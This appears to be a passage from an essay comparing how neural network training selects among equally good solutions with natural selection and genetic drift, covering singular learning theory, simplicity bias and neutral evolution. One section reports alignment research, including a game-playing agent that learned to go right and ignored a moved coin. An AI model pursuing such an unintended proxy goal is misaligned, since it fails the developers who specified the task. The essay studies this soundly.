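Selection explains why the *Cerion* snails have white shells, but not which of the twelve combinations a population has. If a biologist discovered that one way of growing a white shell uses less calcium, the combinations would no longer be equally good, and selection could explain that part of the choice too. Similarly, on the implicit-objective view, networks with equal loss may not be equally good, because training also minimizes something the loss leaves out.

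In the two-weight model, this answers the argument about A and B. The solutions (1, 2) and (3, 1) have the same loss, but their sums of squares are 5 and 10. A model of training that includes only the loss cannot predict the answer on the new input. If it also uses the smallest norm as a tie-breaker, it predicts 1, and nobody has to follow the steps of a run that began at zero. Adaptationist explanation would be sound if the score included the norm as well as the loss.

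The implicit objective depends on the starting point. A run from (2, 0) ends at (2.6, 1.2) although (1, 2) has a smaller norm, so the quantity minimized is distance from the starting point. The maximum-margin theorem avoids this problem because it holds for every starting point.

A more basic worry is that meeting the criterion is not why training reached these solutions. No step of the run from (0, 0) compares (1, 2) with (3, 1). The weights move along (1, 2) because the training input is (1, 2), and this straight path meets the line of solutions at right angles, so it ends at the solution nearest the start. The small norm looks like a by-product of the geometry. Bartlett and colleagues also call the bias of training algorithms a "by-product", and Gronich and Vardi note that none of the algorithms they study optimizes the margin directly.

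A defender can reply that natural selection does not measure fitness either. Biologists explain by fitness because selection responds to differences in it, and training may likewise respond to differences in norm or flatness without representing them. Sober's toy suggests how to check whether it does, since one can change a ball's size and see whether it still falls through.

Label-noise SGD passes this check, since a model placed at a sharp zero-loss solution moves toward a flatter one. Gradient descent on separable data also passes, because the weights turn toward the widest margin from any starting point. In that case the loss determines which solution is selected, because among very large weights of equal size, those with the widest margin have the lowest loss. Developers can also choose an algorithm for its criterion. Damian and colleagues mention using label noise as an extra regularizer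 in large-batch training when the standard ones are not enough.

Training does not always minimize the norm. A model placed at (5, 0) stays there, although its squares sum to 25 and those of (1, 2) sum to 5. A run from zero does end at the solution with the smallest norm, but it gets there because of its starting point and the direction of the gradient.

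## The view that volume and degeneracy decide

According to the implicit-objective view, training reached solution A rather than solution B because A does better on a second quantity. A rival view explains the outcome without a second quantity. Solutions differ enormously in how many nearby parameter settings have nearly the same loss. If training ends somewhere in the low-loss region, it will probably end where most of that region is, as a dart thrown blindly at a world map usually lands in an ocean.

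### What random weights compute

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes with that setting. Many settings can produce the same function, but some functions account for a far larger share of the settings than others.

A single neuron is enough to see this. Suppose two switches control a lamp, and the neuron predicts "on" whenever $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is positive, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. Drawing $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ at random between −1 and 1 gives "always off" 27 percent of the time and "always on" another 27 percent. An even split among the 16 possible rules for two switches would give each about 6 percent. Twelve other rules get 2 or 4 percent each. XOR and its opposite never come up, because one neuron cannot compute them.

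Suppose a learner has seen two examples, both with the second switch down and the lamp off. The neuron can compute four rules that fit these examples. If the learner keeps drawing weights until they fit, the result is "always off" 72 percent of the time. This simple rule comes up most often because more weight settings compute it than compute any of the other three, even though the procedure includes no test for simplicity.

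Drawing weights and discarding the ones that don't fit the data is a form of Bayesian inference. The prior is the set of probabilities before any data arrive, and the posterior is the set of probabilities afterwards.

Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported the same imbalance in real networks in 2018. With seven yes-or-no inputs there are $2^{128}$ possible rules, and random parameters gave simple rules, whose tables of answers compress well, many orders of magnitude more often than complex ones. In 2021 Mingard and colleagues found that, among functions that fit the data, the probability of SGD reaching a function was strongly correlated with the probability of random sampling producing it. In 2025 they described networks as having an inbuilt Occam's razor. Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, so choosing uniformly among them would nearly always give a complex one. In their account,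 the network's bias toward simple functions is just strong enough to cancel this. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, treat the match between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis with some support, not a theorem.

### The preference depends on the architecture

The lamp rule "always off" gets so many draws partly because of an arbitrary choice in how the switches are coded. If a switch that is down is coded as −1 instead of 0, and the weights are drawn as before, "always off" gets 8 percent of the draws instead of 27. After the same two examples, it gets 29 percent instead of 72. The data and the set of rules that the neuron can compute are unchanged.

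Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found that the same is true of larger networks. They gave untrained networks random weights and recorded the outputs on a grid of inputs. For a network with two inputs, the outputs form a grayscale picture. They measured the picture's complexity by how much of it consists of high-frequency waves, how high the powers are in a polynomial that reproduces it, and how badly it compresses. The three measures mostly agreed.

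Virtually all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. These networks can represent complex functions, but only with finely adjusted weights that random sampling almost never produces. Networks with other activation functions, such as tanh or a sine wave, computed much more complex functions as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, pushed every network toward simple functions, while multiplying internal signals together pushed networks toward complex ones.

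Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, so its output with random weights looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless. In their experiments, the complexity of a network's function before training was strongly correlated with the function's complexity after training. Networks whose functions were complex before training did better on some tasks that need complex functions.

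So the simplicity bias of ordinary networks comes largely from components that developers adopted, often for other reasons. Width had no effect on complexity in these tests. This counts against using volume to explain why larger networks generalize better, though the three complexity measures may be too coarse to detect the relevant difference.

### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Sampling counts settings by trying many of them. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades, describes the same quantity through the geometry around each solution. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a short introduction to the theory for mathematicians.

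Pick a solution and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, and measure the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ of the nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's. As the tolerance shrinks, the volume shrinks too, and for smooth enough losses it follows a fixed law:

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the multiplicity $m$ is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. When the learning coefficient is low, the region shrinks slowly, so many near-optimal settings remain.

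The losses $a^2 + b^2$ and $a^2b^2$ are both defined on the square where $a$ and $b$ lie between −1 and 1, which has an area of 4. The first is a bowl, and the settings within the tolerance $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so the coefficient is 1. The second is zero wherever either number is zero, so its solutions form a cross.

| Tolerance | Area for the bowl, $a^2 + b^2$ | Area for the product, $a^2b^2$ |
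|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

With each step down the table, the disc shrinks by a factor of 100, but the cross shrinks only by factors of 6 and 7. The cross has coefficient 1/2 and multiplicity 2. Wang and Murfet interpret the coefficient as the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting whose loss is half as far above the minimum, which is one bit in the bowl and about half a bit in the cross.

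The product loss is a small model of a spare neuron. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by $a$ and passes it on with weight $b$, and the rest of the network already fits the data, so this neuron should contribute nothing. If either weight is zero, the other can be anything. In an ordinary model, where the loss is bowl-shaped around a single best setting, the coefficient is half the number of parameters, but in networks it can be much lower. The two weights here add 1/2 to the coefficient instead of 1. A network that solves a task with few neurons and leaves the others idle therefore has a lower coefficient than one that needs them all, and in this sense the theory treats degenerate solutions as simple.

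Degeneracy differs from the flatness that label-noise SGD favours. For the loss $(ab-1)^2$, every solution has a coefficient of 1/2, but the low-loss strip is about one and a half times as wide at (1, 1) as at (2.06, 0.49) at every tolerance. This difference in flatness changes the constant $c$. When two solutions have different coefficients, their exponents differ, so the ratio between their volumes grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks.

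The coefficient also doesn't distinguish between some solutions. In the model with two weights and one data point, it is 1/2 everywhere on the line of solutions, so it cannot explain why training would end at (1, 2) rather than (3, 1).

### What the coefficient does to the odds

A Bayesian learner weights each parameter setting by its prior probability times $e^{-nL}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $L$ is the average loss. The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the right answer. Adding up these weights over a neighbourhood gives that neighbourhood's share of the posterior, up to a common factor. The negative logarithm of the sum is called the free energy, so a low free energy means a large share.

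A rough argument gives its size. If a setting's loss is more than about $1/n$ above the best in the neighbourhood, the factor $e^{-nL}$ makes its weight negligible. What remains is roughly the volume at tolerance $1/n$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, times $e^{-nL}$ for the best setting. Taking the negative logarithm gives

$$\text{free energy} \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

Watanabe proved the precise version, which has a smaller term involving the multiplicity and a remainder that stays bounded. For two solutions A and B, the logarithm of the odds in favour of A is then

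$$n(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n$$

Watanabe calls the resulting choice between neighbourhoods internal model selection. If A and B have equal loss, the first term vanishes and the choice depends on the coefficients. If A's coefficient is lower by 2, then with 10,000 examples the odds in favour of A are $10{,}000^2$, or about $10^8$ to 1. The odds grow with more data of the same kind, because the two losses stay equal.

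If the losses differ, the outcome depends on the amount of data. Suppose A has a coefficient of 10 and B a coefficient of 30, but A's loss is higher by 0.01. The loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the coefficient term only to $\log n$, so B is favored once $n$ is large enough.

| Examples | Loss term | Coefficient term | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −20 | 152 | about $10^{57}$ to 1 for A |
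| 19,000 | −190 | 197 | about 1,100 to 1 for A |
| 21,000 | −210 | 199 | about 57,000 to 1 for B |

The two terms cancel at about 19,800 examples. The preference for the simpler, less accurate solution is strongest at 2,000 examples, and the switch to the more accurate one is abrupt. These figures leave out the bounded terms. If the bounded terms differed by 5 between the two solutions, the switch would move by about 560 examples, but the odds in the equal-loss case would change by a factor of about 150.

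### Transformers that leave the simpler solution

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, looked for such a switch in trained networks. Each training sequence had a task, which was a hidden list of eight numbers. The sequence showed 16 inputs, each followed by an answer calculated from the input and the task, plus noise. The transformer had to predict each answer from its input and the earlier pairs. The tasks came from a fixed set of $M$ tasks.

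A network can do well by using ridge regression, which estimates the task from the pairs in the sequence alone and works just as well on tasks outside the set. It can also do well by storing the $M$ tasks and working out which of them the sequence resembles. Storing the tasks gives a lower loss on the training sequences, but as the set grows, this advantage shrinks and the network has more to store. Carroll and colleagues therefore expected the storing solution to have a higher coefficient when $M$ was larger. For intermediate values of $M$, the formula then implies that a network should approach ridge regression first and leave it later.

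They trained two-layer transformers with about 2.65 million parameters, varying the number of training tasks $M$ from one to 32,768 and also using an unlimited supply. When $M$ was between 16 and 128, the error on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose again as the networks specialized. With very few tasks, the networks learned the storing strategy directly, and with 362 or more they learned ridge regression and kept it. The estimated coefficient of the fully trained networks rose with $M$ and passed that of the ridge networks around the value of $M$ where the fall and rise in error first appeared.

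The experiment matches the formula only in its general pattern, since the formula concerns the number of examples in a Bayesian calculation and the experiment followed SGD through its training steps. The estimated coefficient of the networks that stored the tasks also stopped rising above 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. The most serious mismatch is at 362 tasks and above. Storing the tasks still gives a slightly lower loss there, so by the formula it should eventually be favored, but the networks never left ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest too little training, limited capacity or a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning as possible explanations, and leave the question open.

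### Choosing a solution by changing the data

The two strategies in that experiment have different losses, but Wang and Murfet tested a case in which the losses are tied. They trained transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses is properly nested. They removed from the training data every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is not nested, such as "))((". A network could then fit all the training data either by accepting nested strings or by accepting strings with equal numbers of each parenthesis. The removed strings show which rule a network has learned, because only the nesting rule rejects them.

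Wang and Murfet measured how adding weight to each training string would change the estimated coefficient at each solution. The strings that stood out for networks that had learned the nesting rule were nested strings with two extra closing parentheses at the end, which both rules reject. They predicted that adding such strings would raise the nesting solution's coefficient without changing the counting solution's, and their measurements confirmed this. They then trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

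| Training data | Mean accuracy on the removed strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More strings that are almost nested | 0.004 |
| More strings with almost equal numbers | 0.497 |

With extra almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. The other change made the nesting rule more common, as Wang and Murfet intended, but they had designed it to do so by raising the counting solution's coefficient. Instead, both solutions' coefficients fell, and the nesting solution's fell further.

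This is the best evidence so far that the coefficient bears on which of two tied solutions SGD reaches, since both rules give the same answers on the added examples. But strings that are hard for a nesting network also change the gradient at every step, so they might turn training away from that rule whatever the volumes around the two solutions. The results on the original data raise a further doubt, because most networks learned to count but some learned to nest. Taken literally, the formula gives odds of 10,000 to 1 at 10,000 examples even when the coefficients differ by only 1, so a mixed result would require nearly equal coefficients or bounded terms that happen to offset the difference.

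In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) made a similar prediction for a transformer trained on square-grid patterns in which filled cells form a path from bottom to top. Their measurements indicated that the network would learn about paths faster from sparser patterns, and retraining on sparser data confirmed this. The result supports using the measurements to predict how networks trained by SGD behave, but it concerns how fast a network learns, not which of several equally good solutions it learns.

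### A simple solution that nobody wanted

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the formula to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Developers mostly pursue alignment by choosing training data, which may encode thousands of pages' worth of rules, exceptions and moral distinctions. A network could satisfy most of these with a simpler strategy that misses their point. Even if the aligned solution has the lowest loss, the arithmetic above shows that the simpler one can still have more of the posterior at any realistic amount of data, as the solution with coefficient 10 does below 19,800 examples.

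If the two solutions have equal loss, more data of the same kind keeps raising the odds in favour of the simpler one, which makes matters worse if the developer wanted the other. Levine mentions a game-playing agent that had to collect a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right, and it ignored the coin when the coin was moved. Going right and seeking the coin would both have scored perfectly in training, and nothing in the theory guarantees that the simpler policy is the one the developer intended. Examples that separate the policies would help, because even a small difference in loss grows in proportion to the number of examples.

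The argument depends on the misaligned solution having the lower learning coefficient, which is not the same as being easier to describe in words. It also depends on SGD reaching solutions in roughly the proportions of the Bayesian posterior. Nobody has established either claim. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the settings SGD finds are not necessarily the most probable ones, and offer the argument as a proof of concept.

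### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

The second claim is the weak point of this view. Watanabe's theorems describe a learner that weighs all parameter settings at once, while SGD follows one path from one starting point. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the theory to learning from rewards, describes it as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only conjecturally related to SGD.

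In some models, gradient descent and Bayesian sampling agree exactly. Suppose each weight in the two-weight model starts as a random draw from a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. Gradient descent changes the weights only in the direction (1, 2) and does not change their position along the line of solutions. Over many runs, the predictions for the new input (1, 0) form a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.89. Using the same starting bell curves as a Bayesian prior and keeping only the weights that fit gives exactly the same distribution, so each training run amounts to one draw from the posterior.

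The agreement fails in the product model, because volume predicts where the posterior concentrates but not where gradient flow ends. On the loss $a^2b^2$, gradient flow leaves $a^2 - b^2$ unchanged, so a run that starts at (0.8, 0.6) ends at about (0.53, 0). Gradient flow reaches the centre of the cross only if the two weights start equal in size. The posterior, however, concentrates around the centre, and at a tolerance of one in a million, the central 1 percent of the square holds 42 percent of the near-optimal area.

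Random noise might close the gap. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied gradient descent with equal noise in every direction, in the limit of small learning rates, for parameters that start at zero loss. On the loss $a^4b^2$, the solutions again form a cross. The coefficient is 1/2 along the line $b = 0$ and 1/4 along the line $a = 0$. Suppose a run starts on the line $b = 0$, at $a = 0.5$. Noise keeps moving $b$ away from zero, which raises the loss in proportion to $a^4$. The slope therefore pushes $a$ toward zero on average, and the push grows without limit as $a$ gets closer. The run ends up on the line with the lower coefficient and stays there. For $a^2b^2$, the same reasoning implies that the run reaches the centre of the cross and stays there. In general, Larsson finds that the parameters should move through more and more degenerate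 sets of solutions until they can reach none more degenerate.

This gives the volume view the mechanism it lacked, but only under restrictive conditions. Larsson describes the limiting motion but does not prove that the actual process converges to it. The argument requires a loss given by convergent power series, which excludes ReLU networks. It also requires noise that continues at zero loss, whereas the noise of ordinary SGD stops there. Label noise does continue, but it isn't equally strong in every direction, and Larsson's methods do not yet cover such noise.

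*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) starts from measurements of how far the weights travel. Late in training they move more slowly than ordinary random jitter would carry them, like particles diffusing through porous rock. Hennick and De Baerdemacker model SGD as this kind of diffusion and derive where the weights settle. The result is a version of the Bayesian posterior, adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each place. SGD concentrates on some regions more than the Bayesian posterior does, because it cannot reach the rest. The derivation assumes large batches and a region where the learning coefficient is roughly constant, so it covers weight settings around one solution and is of little use for predicting a choice between a solution with coefficient 10 and one with coefficient 30.

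### Measuring the coefficient

Exact local learning coefficients are hard to obtain. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that each model usually needs its own mathematical analysis, and that one earlier upper bound is far from the known value in some cases. Exact results do exist for special networks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives them for shallow networks with a squaring activation, to study how a network that has memorized its data can later generalize.

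For larger networks, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling. They start from a trained solution $w^*$, let the parameters wander nearby under gradient steps with added noise, and record how far the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss nearby} - \text{loss at } w^*\big)$$

Here $\beta$ controls how widely the parameters vary, and another setting keeps them close to $w^*$. In the two-dimensional bowl, the average rise is $1/(n\beta)$, so the formula gives 1, the correct value. For a network with millions of parameters, the correct value is usually unknown, and the estimate depends on the chosen settings and on how thoroughly the sampler explores. Hitchcock and colleagues cite studies showing that the method recovers information about the geometry around a solution. The experiments with transformers mostly compare estimates made in the same way, which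 doesn't require each value to be accurate. But the formula for the odds multiplies any error in the difference between two estimates by $\log n$ and then exponentiates it, so estimates that are good enough to rank two solutions may be too inaccurate to predict how often training reaches each.

### Whether degeneracy explains good predictions

In 2023, Joar Skalse argued that singular learning theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize, a criticism that would stand even if SGD were perfectly Bayesian. A low learning coefficient means that many of the architecture's settings produce a function, but this alone is no reason to expect the function to be right. For the neuron with 0-and-1 inputs, a large share of the settings produce "always off" whether or not the real lamp is always off.

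A defender of this view can cite Watanabe's theorem that, when the network can represent the true pattern, the Bayesian prediction has an expected excess loss of about $\lambda/n$ on new examples, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\lambda$ is the coefficient of the solutions that represent the truth. With 10,000 training examples and a coefficient of 10, that is 0.001. A model with 1,000 parameters and no degeneracy has a coefficient of 500, so its expected excess loss is 0.05. A wrong function may have many more parameter settings than the right one, but its loss is higher, so enough data will rule it out.

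That answers part of the criticism. The theorem shows that a network learns quickly if the truth has a low coefficient in its architecture, but not that the patterns in photographs or language have low coefficients there, which is the main question for anyone asking why networks generalize. The experiments of Teney and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence, since they found that common components favour low-frequency functions and that a network without that preference was practically useless. The match between architecture and world is still only an observation about the networks people have built. The theorem also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data. It treats two rules that agree on everything from that source as the same truth, so it can't determine which is right on other data.

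It is also not known whether the most degenerate solution works internally in a way that people could recognize. Levine poses this as an open problem for networks that add numbers on a clock face, where the known solutions place the numbers around circles. Whether every solution with the lowest coefficient must do so is open even for a clock with five numbers and a network with nine hidden neurons.

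Even if the answer is yes, volume cannot explain why a network uses one spacing around the circle rather than another. If the number of hours is prime, as with the 59-hour clock, multiplying every number by the same nonzero amount turns a network with one spacing into a network with another. When the training data contain every sum, the two networks have the same loss and the same learning coefficient. Levine notes that the spacing varies from one random start to the next.

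## The view that much of the choice is neutral, as in genetic drift

Different random starts lead a network trained to add on a clock to different spacings around the circle, and perhaps nothing favours the spacing that a given run reaches. Biologists have a detailed account of what to expect in such cases. The neutral theory of molecular evolution, which the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed in 1968, concerns mutations that spread through a population although they bring no advantage.

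### How a useless mutation spreads

A population of 1,000 diploid animals has 2,000 copies of each gene, because each animal carries two. If the copies in the next generation are random draws from the present ones, some copies will by luck leave two or three descendants and others will leave none. Biologists call the resulting change in the proportions of gene variants genetic drift. Eventually, every copy will descend from just one of the present 2,000. If no copy has an advantage, each is equally likely to be that ancestor. A new neutral mutation starts on one copy, so its chance of spreading to the whole population, which biologists call fixation, is 1 in 2,000.

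Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, worked out the chance for a mutation that does make a difference:

$$U = \frac{1 - e^{-2s}}{1 - e^{-4Ns}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of breeding individuals and $s$ is the advantage, so a copy with $s = 0.01$ leaves 1 percent more descendants on average. A negative $s$ is a disadvantage.

| Mutation | Chance of fixation, $N$ = 1,000 | Chance of fixation, $N$ = 100,000 |
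|---|---|---|
| 1% advantage | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.01% advantage | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| Neutral | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| 0.01% disadvantage | 0.0004 | practically 0 |

Even a mutation with a 1 percent advantage disappears 98 times out of 100, usually while only a few animals carry it. In the smaller population, an advantage of 0.01 percent raises the chance of fixation only from 0.0005 to 0.0006. In the larger one, the same advantage makes fixation 40 times as likely as it is for a neutral mutation. Whether a mutation is effectively neutral therefore depends on population size as well as on the mutation's effect. Tomoko Ohta built this into the nearly neutral theory, which predicts that small populations will accumulate slightly harmful mutations.

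### A rate that does not depend on population size

Suppose each new copy of the genome carries two new neutral mutations on average, which was Kimura's estimate for mammals. A population of 1,000 then produces 4,000 of them per generation, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of fixation, so on average two become fixed. A population of a million produces 4 million, each with a 1 in 2 million chance, so the average is again two. In general, a population of $N$ with $\mu$ neutral mutations per genome copy produces $2N\mu$ new mutations per generation, each with a $1/(2N)$ chance of fixation. The product is $\mu$, so neutral mutations become fixed at the rate at which they arise in a single copy.

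Kimura (1968), in *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, used this result to explain why DNA changes faster than selection seemed to allow. Comparisons of proteins between species suggested that a chain of 100 amino acids changes about once in 28 million years. Across a mammal's whole genome, that rate meant that one DNA letter replaced another throughout the population roughly every two years. J. B. S. Haldane had estimated that selection could replace a gene variant only about once every 300 generations, because each replacement requires many animals without the new variant to die or fail to breed. Kimura concluded that most replacements must be nearly neutral.

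De Jong, van Oosterhout and colleagues (2024), in *Moderating the neutralist–selectionist debate*, list the cost of selection among the invalid arguments against Kimura's opponents. They also correct a common misreading of the neutral theory. Neutralists agree that selection removes harmful mutations and sometimes spreads useful ones, but they claim that most changes that reach fixation do so by drift.

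Selection keeps a protein working, while chance largely determines which of many working versions a species has. The analogy carries over well to training, where the fall in loss could explain why training produces a network that fits the data, and chance could explain which such network it produces.

### Neutrality as a null hypothesis

The neutral theory also provides a null hypothesis, a prediction of what the data should look like if no variant has an advantage. In 1991, John McDonald and Martin Kreitman tested such a prediction on the gene for alcohol dehydrogenase in three species of fruit fly. If DNA changes spread through a whole species only by chance, whether or not they alter the protein, then protein-altering changes should make up about the same share of the differences between species as of the variation within them. McDonald and Kreitman found 2 protein-altering changes out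 of 44 within species but 7 out of 24 between them, and concluded that selection had caused some of the protein-altering changes to spread.

Before explaining a difference by an advantage, a biologist can thus check whether chance would have produced the same pattern. This partly answers Gould and Lewontin's complaint that no evidence could count against adaptive explanation. But De Jong and colleagues warn that many tests assume strict neutrality, in which selection plays no part. No version of the neutral theory claims this, so rejecting strict neutrality does not refute the theory.

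### Parts that become necessary without being useful

Neutral changes can also make an organism more complicated, through a process that Arlin Stoltzfus described in 1999 and biologists call constructive neutral evolution. Suppose a protein works alone but happens to stick to a second protein, which holds it in shape. A mutation that would once have made the first protein fall apart now does no harm, so it can spread by drift to the whole population. The organism then needs both proteins, although the pair does nothing that the first didn't do alone. Many different mutations can deepen this dependence, but reversing it would take a specific repair.

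Something similar can happen in a network. Suppose two neurons contribute $a$ and $b$ to an output whose target is 5, with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b-5)^2$. At (5, 0), removing the second neuron changes nothing. If random changes shift the contributions to (3, 2) while keeping their sum at 5, removing it raises the loss from 0 to 2. The network now depends on the second neuron, although the shift did not lower the loss.

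Researchers often test what a part of a network does by deleting it and measuring how much worse the network performs. As the example shows, this test can establish that the network depends on a part without explaining how the part arose. A spandrel also starts without a purpose of its own, but in this example the network would fail without the part.

### Robust genotypes and frequent shapes

Drift does not treat all neutral variants alike. Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, its genetic sequence, from its phenotype, the form or function that the sequence produces. According to *Entropic contribution to phenotype fitness* (2023), an astronomically large number of genotypes can produce the same phenotype, and single mutations typically link them into large neutral networks. (These have nothing to do with neural networks.)

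Suppose a neutral network has three equally fit genotypes, A, B and C, and each can mutate in two ways. B can turn into A or C. A and C can each turn into B, but their other mutation is fatal. If mutations are so rare that the whole population nearly always has one genotype, it spends a third of its time at each in the long run. If the population is large and many animals mutate in each generation, all of B's mutant offspring survive but only half of A's and C's do. The population then settles at 41 percent B and 29 percent each for A and C. B is more common because it is more robust to mutation, even though it is no fitter. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020), a review of such systems, describes evolution as naturally tending toward the most robust genotypes.

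At a high enough mutation rate, robustness can outweigh speed of reproduction. In 2001, Claus Wilke, Christoph Adami and colleagues demonstrated this with self-copying computer programs and called it "survival of the flattest". Suppose one program copies itself 20 percent faster than another but has 60 places where a mutation is fatal, while the slower one has 20. With a mutation rate of 0.1 percent per place, their rates of successful copying are 1.13 and 0.98, so the faster program wins. With a rate of 1 percent, they are 0.66 and 0.82, so the slower one wins.

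This complicates the neutral view, because when robustness affects the outcome, noise favours some variants over others that seem equally good. Label-noise SGD is a close parallel in training, since it moves along the zero-loss surface toward flatter solutions.

Some phenotypes also arise far more often than others because more genotypes produce them. In *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map*, Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015) studied how RNA strands of up to 126 letters fold. Most sequences fold into an exponentially small fraction of the physically possible shapes. They use this to explain why evolution has repeatedly produced some structures, such as the hammerhead ribozyme (an RNA molecule that cuts RNA), without assuming that those structures are the best ones. Louis also worked on the 2018 and 2021 studies that found a similar imbalance in neural networks with random weights.

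*The arrival of the frequent* (2014) examines how this bias can influence which phenotype a population adopts, even under selection. Suppose one new phenotype has a 1 percent advantage and another a 2 percent advantage, but the better one arises 1,000 times less often. The better phenotype is about twice as likely to fix per mutation, so the population will adopt the worse one first about 500 times out of 501. Selection explains why the population leaves its old phenotype, but it usually adopts the worse new one mainly because more genotypes produce it.

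RNA shapes also offer a way to test such an account. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) reports that randomly sampled sequences accurately predicted the distribution of properties of natural non-coding RNA. Random sampling involves no selection, so the match is evidence that much of the pattern needs no adaptive explanation, though it does not show that selection was absent.

### Drift along a zero-loss surface

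In training, the counterpart of a neutral mutation is a change in the weights that does not affect the loss, such as a move along a zero-loss surface. *Thermodynamics of Evolution and the Origin of Life* (2021) defines neutrality the same way for learning and evolution: a variable is neutral if changing it affects neither loss nor fitness.

The counterpart of population size is less obvious. With batches of $B$ examples, the error in SGD's gradient estimate has a variance proportional to $1/B$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error by $\eta$, so the variance it adds to the weights is proportional to $\eta^2/B$. Moving a given distance downhill takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$. Over that distance, the added variance is therefore proportional to

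$$\eta^2/B \times 1/\eta = \eta/B$$

Doubling the learning rate $\eta$ or halving the batch size $B$ doubles the effect of chance, just as halving a population doubles the strength of drift. So $B/\eta$ corresponds to population size.

The random changes are less alike, because mutations can hit any part of a genome, while SGD's noise moves the weights only in directions set by the gradients of individual examples. In the model with two weights and one data point, every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), even if the target is noisy, so SGD never drifts along the line of solutions. If a programmer also adds an independent random nudge to each weight at every step, the weights do drift along it. With nudges of typical size 0.01 and a start at (1, 2), the prediction for the new input (1, 0) is typically about 0.89 away from 1 after 10,000 steps, and the spread keeps growing.

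SGD's noise also fades as the fit improves and stops at zero loss, whereas mutations continue however well adapted a population is. So ordinary SGD can drift while it approaches the zero-loss surface but not after it gets there. Some networks never reach zero loss. A language model, for example, cannot predict every next word with certainty, so its gradients keep varying from batch to batch and its weights keep moving.

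### Fitness against the number of genotypes

Selection and drift can be combined in one formula. In the smaller population of the first table, a mutation with an advantage of 0.01 percent has a chance of about 0.0006, and the reverse mutation, which has the corresponding disadvantage, about 0.0004. If both mutations arise equally often, the population changes in the favourable direction about 1.5 times as readily, and in the long run spends about 1.5 times as long with the better genotype. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, showed that such models match the mathematics of heat. When mutations are rare, the long-run probability of a genotype $g$ is

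$$p(g) \propto e^{\nu F(g)}$$

where $F$ is the logarithm of fitness and $\nu$ is proportional to population size. In the model that *Mount Fuji’s stubby peak* describes, $\nu$ is twice the effective population size, the size that determines how strong drift is. A small population behaves like a hot gas, whose particles often occupy high-energy states.

If $\Omega$ genotypes produce the same phenotype with the same fitness, the probability of the phenotype is proportional to $\Omega e^{\nu F}$. The phenotype with the highest probability is therefore the one with the highest

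$$\text{free fitness} = F + \frac{1}{\nu}\log \Omega$$

Suppose phenotype A has a log fitness 0.001 higher than phenotype B, but 1,000 times as many genotypes produce B. With 1,000 individuals, $\nu$ is 2,000 and B is favoured by about 135 to 1. With 10,000, A is favoured by about 485,000 to 1. The two phenotypes are equally likely at about 3,450 individuals. *Biophysics and population size constrains speciation* describes a real case in the short stretches of DNA that proteins bind to control genes. Few sequences bind well and exponentially more bind less well, so small populations do not reach the highest fitness.

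This is the free energy of singular learning theory with the sign reversed and the units changed. Log fitness corresponds to negative loss, population size to the number of training examples, and the number of genotypes to the volume of low-loss settings. The formulas differ when solutions are tied. If A and B are equally fit, the odds are 1,000 to 1 for B at any population size, because the number of genotypes is fixed. In the learning formula, the volume depends on the amount of data, so the odds between tied solutions with different learning coefficients keep growing as the amount of data increases.

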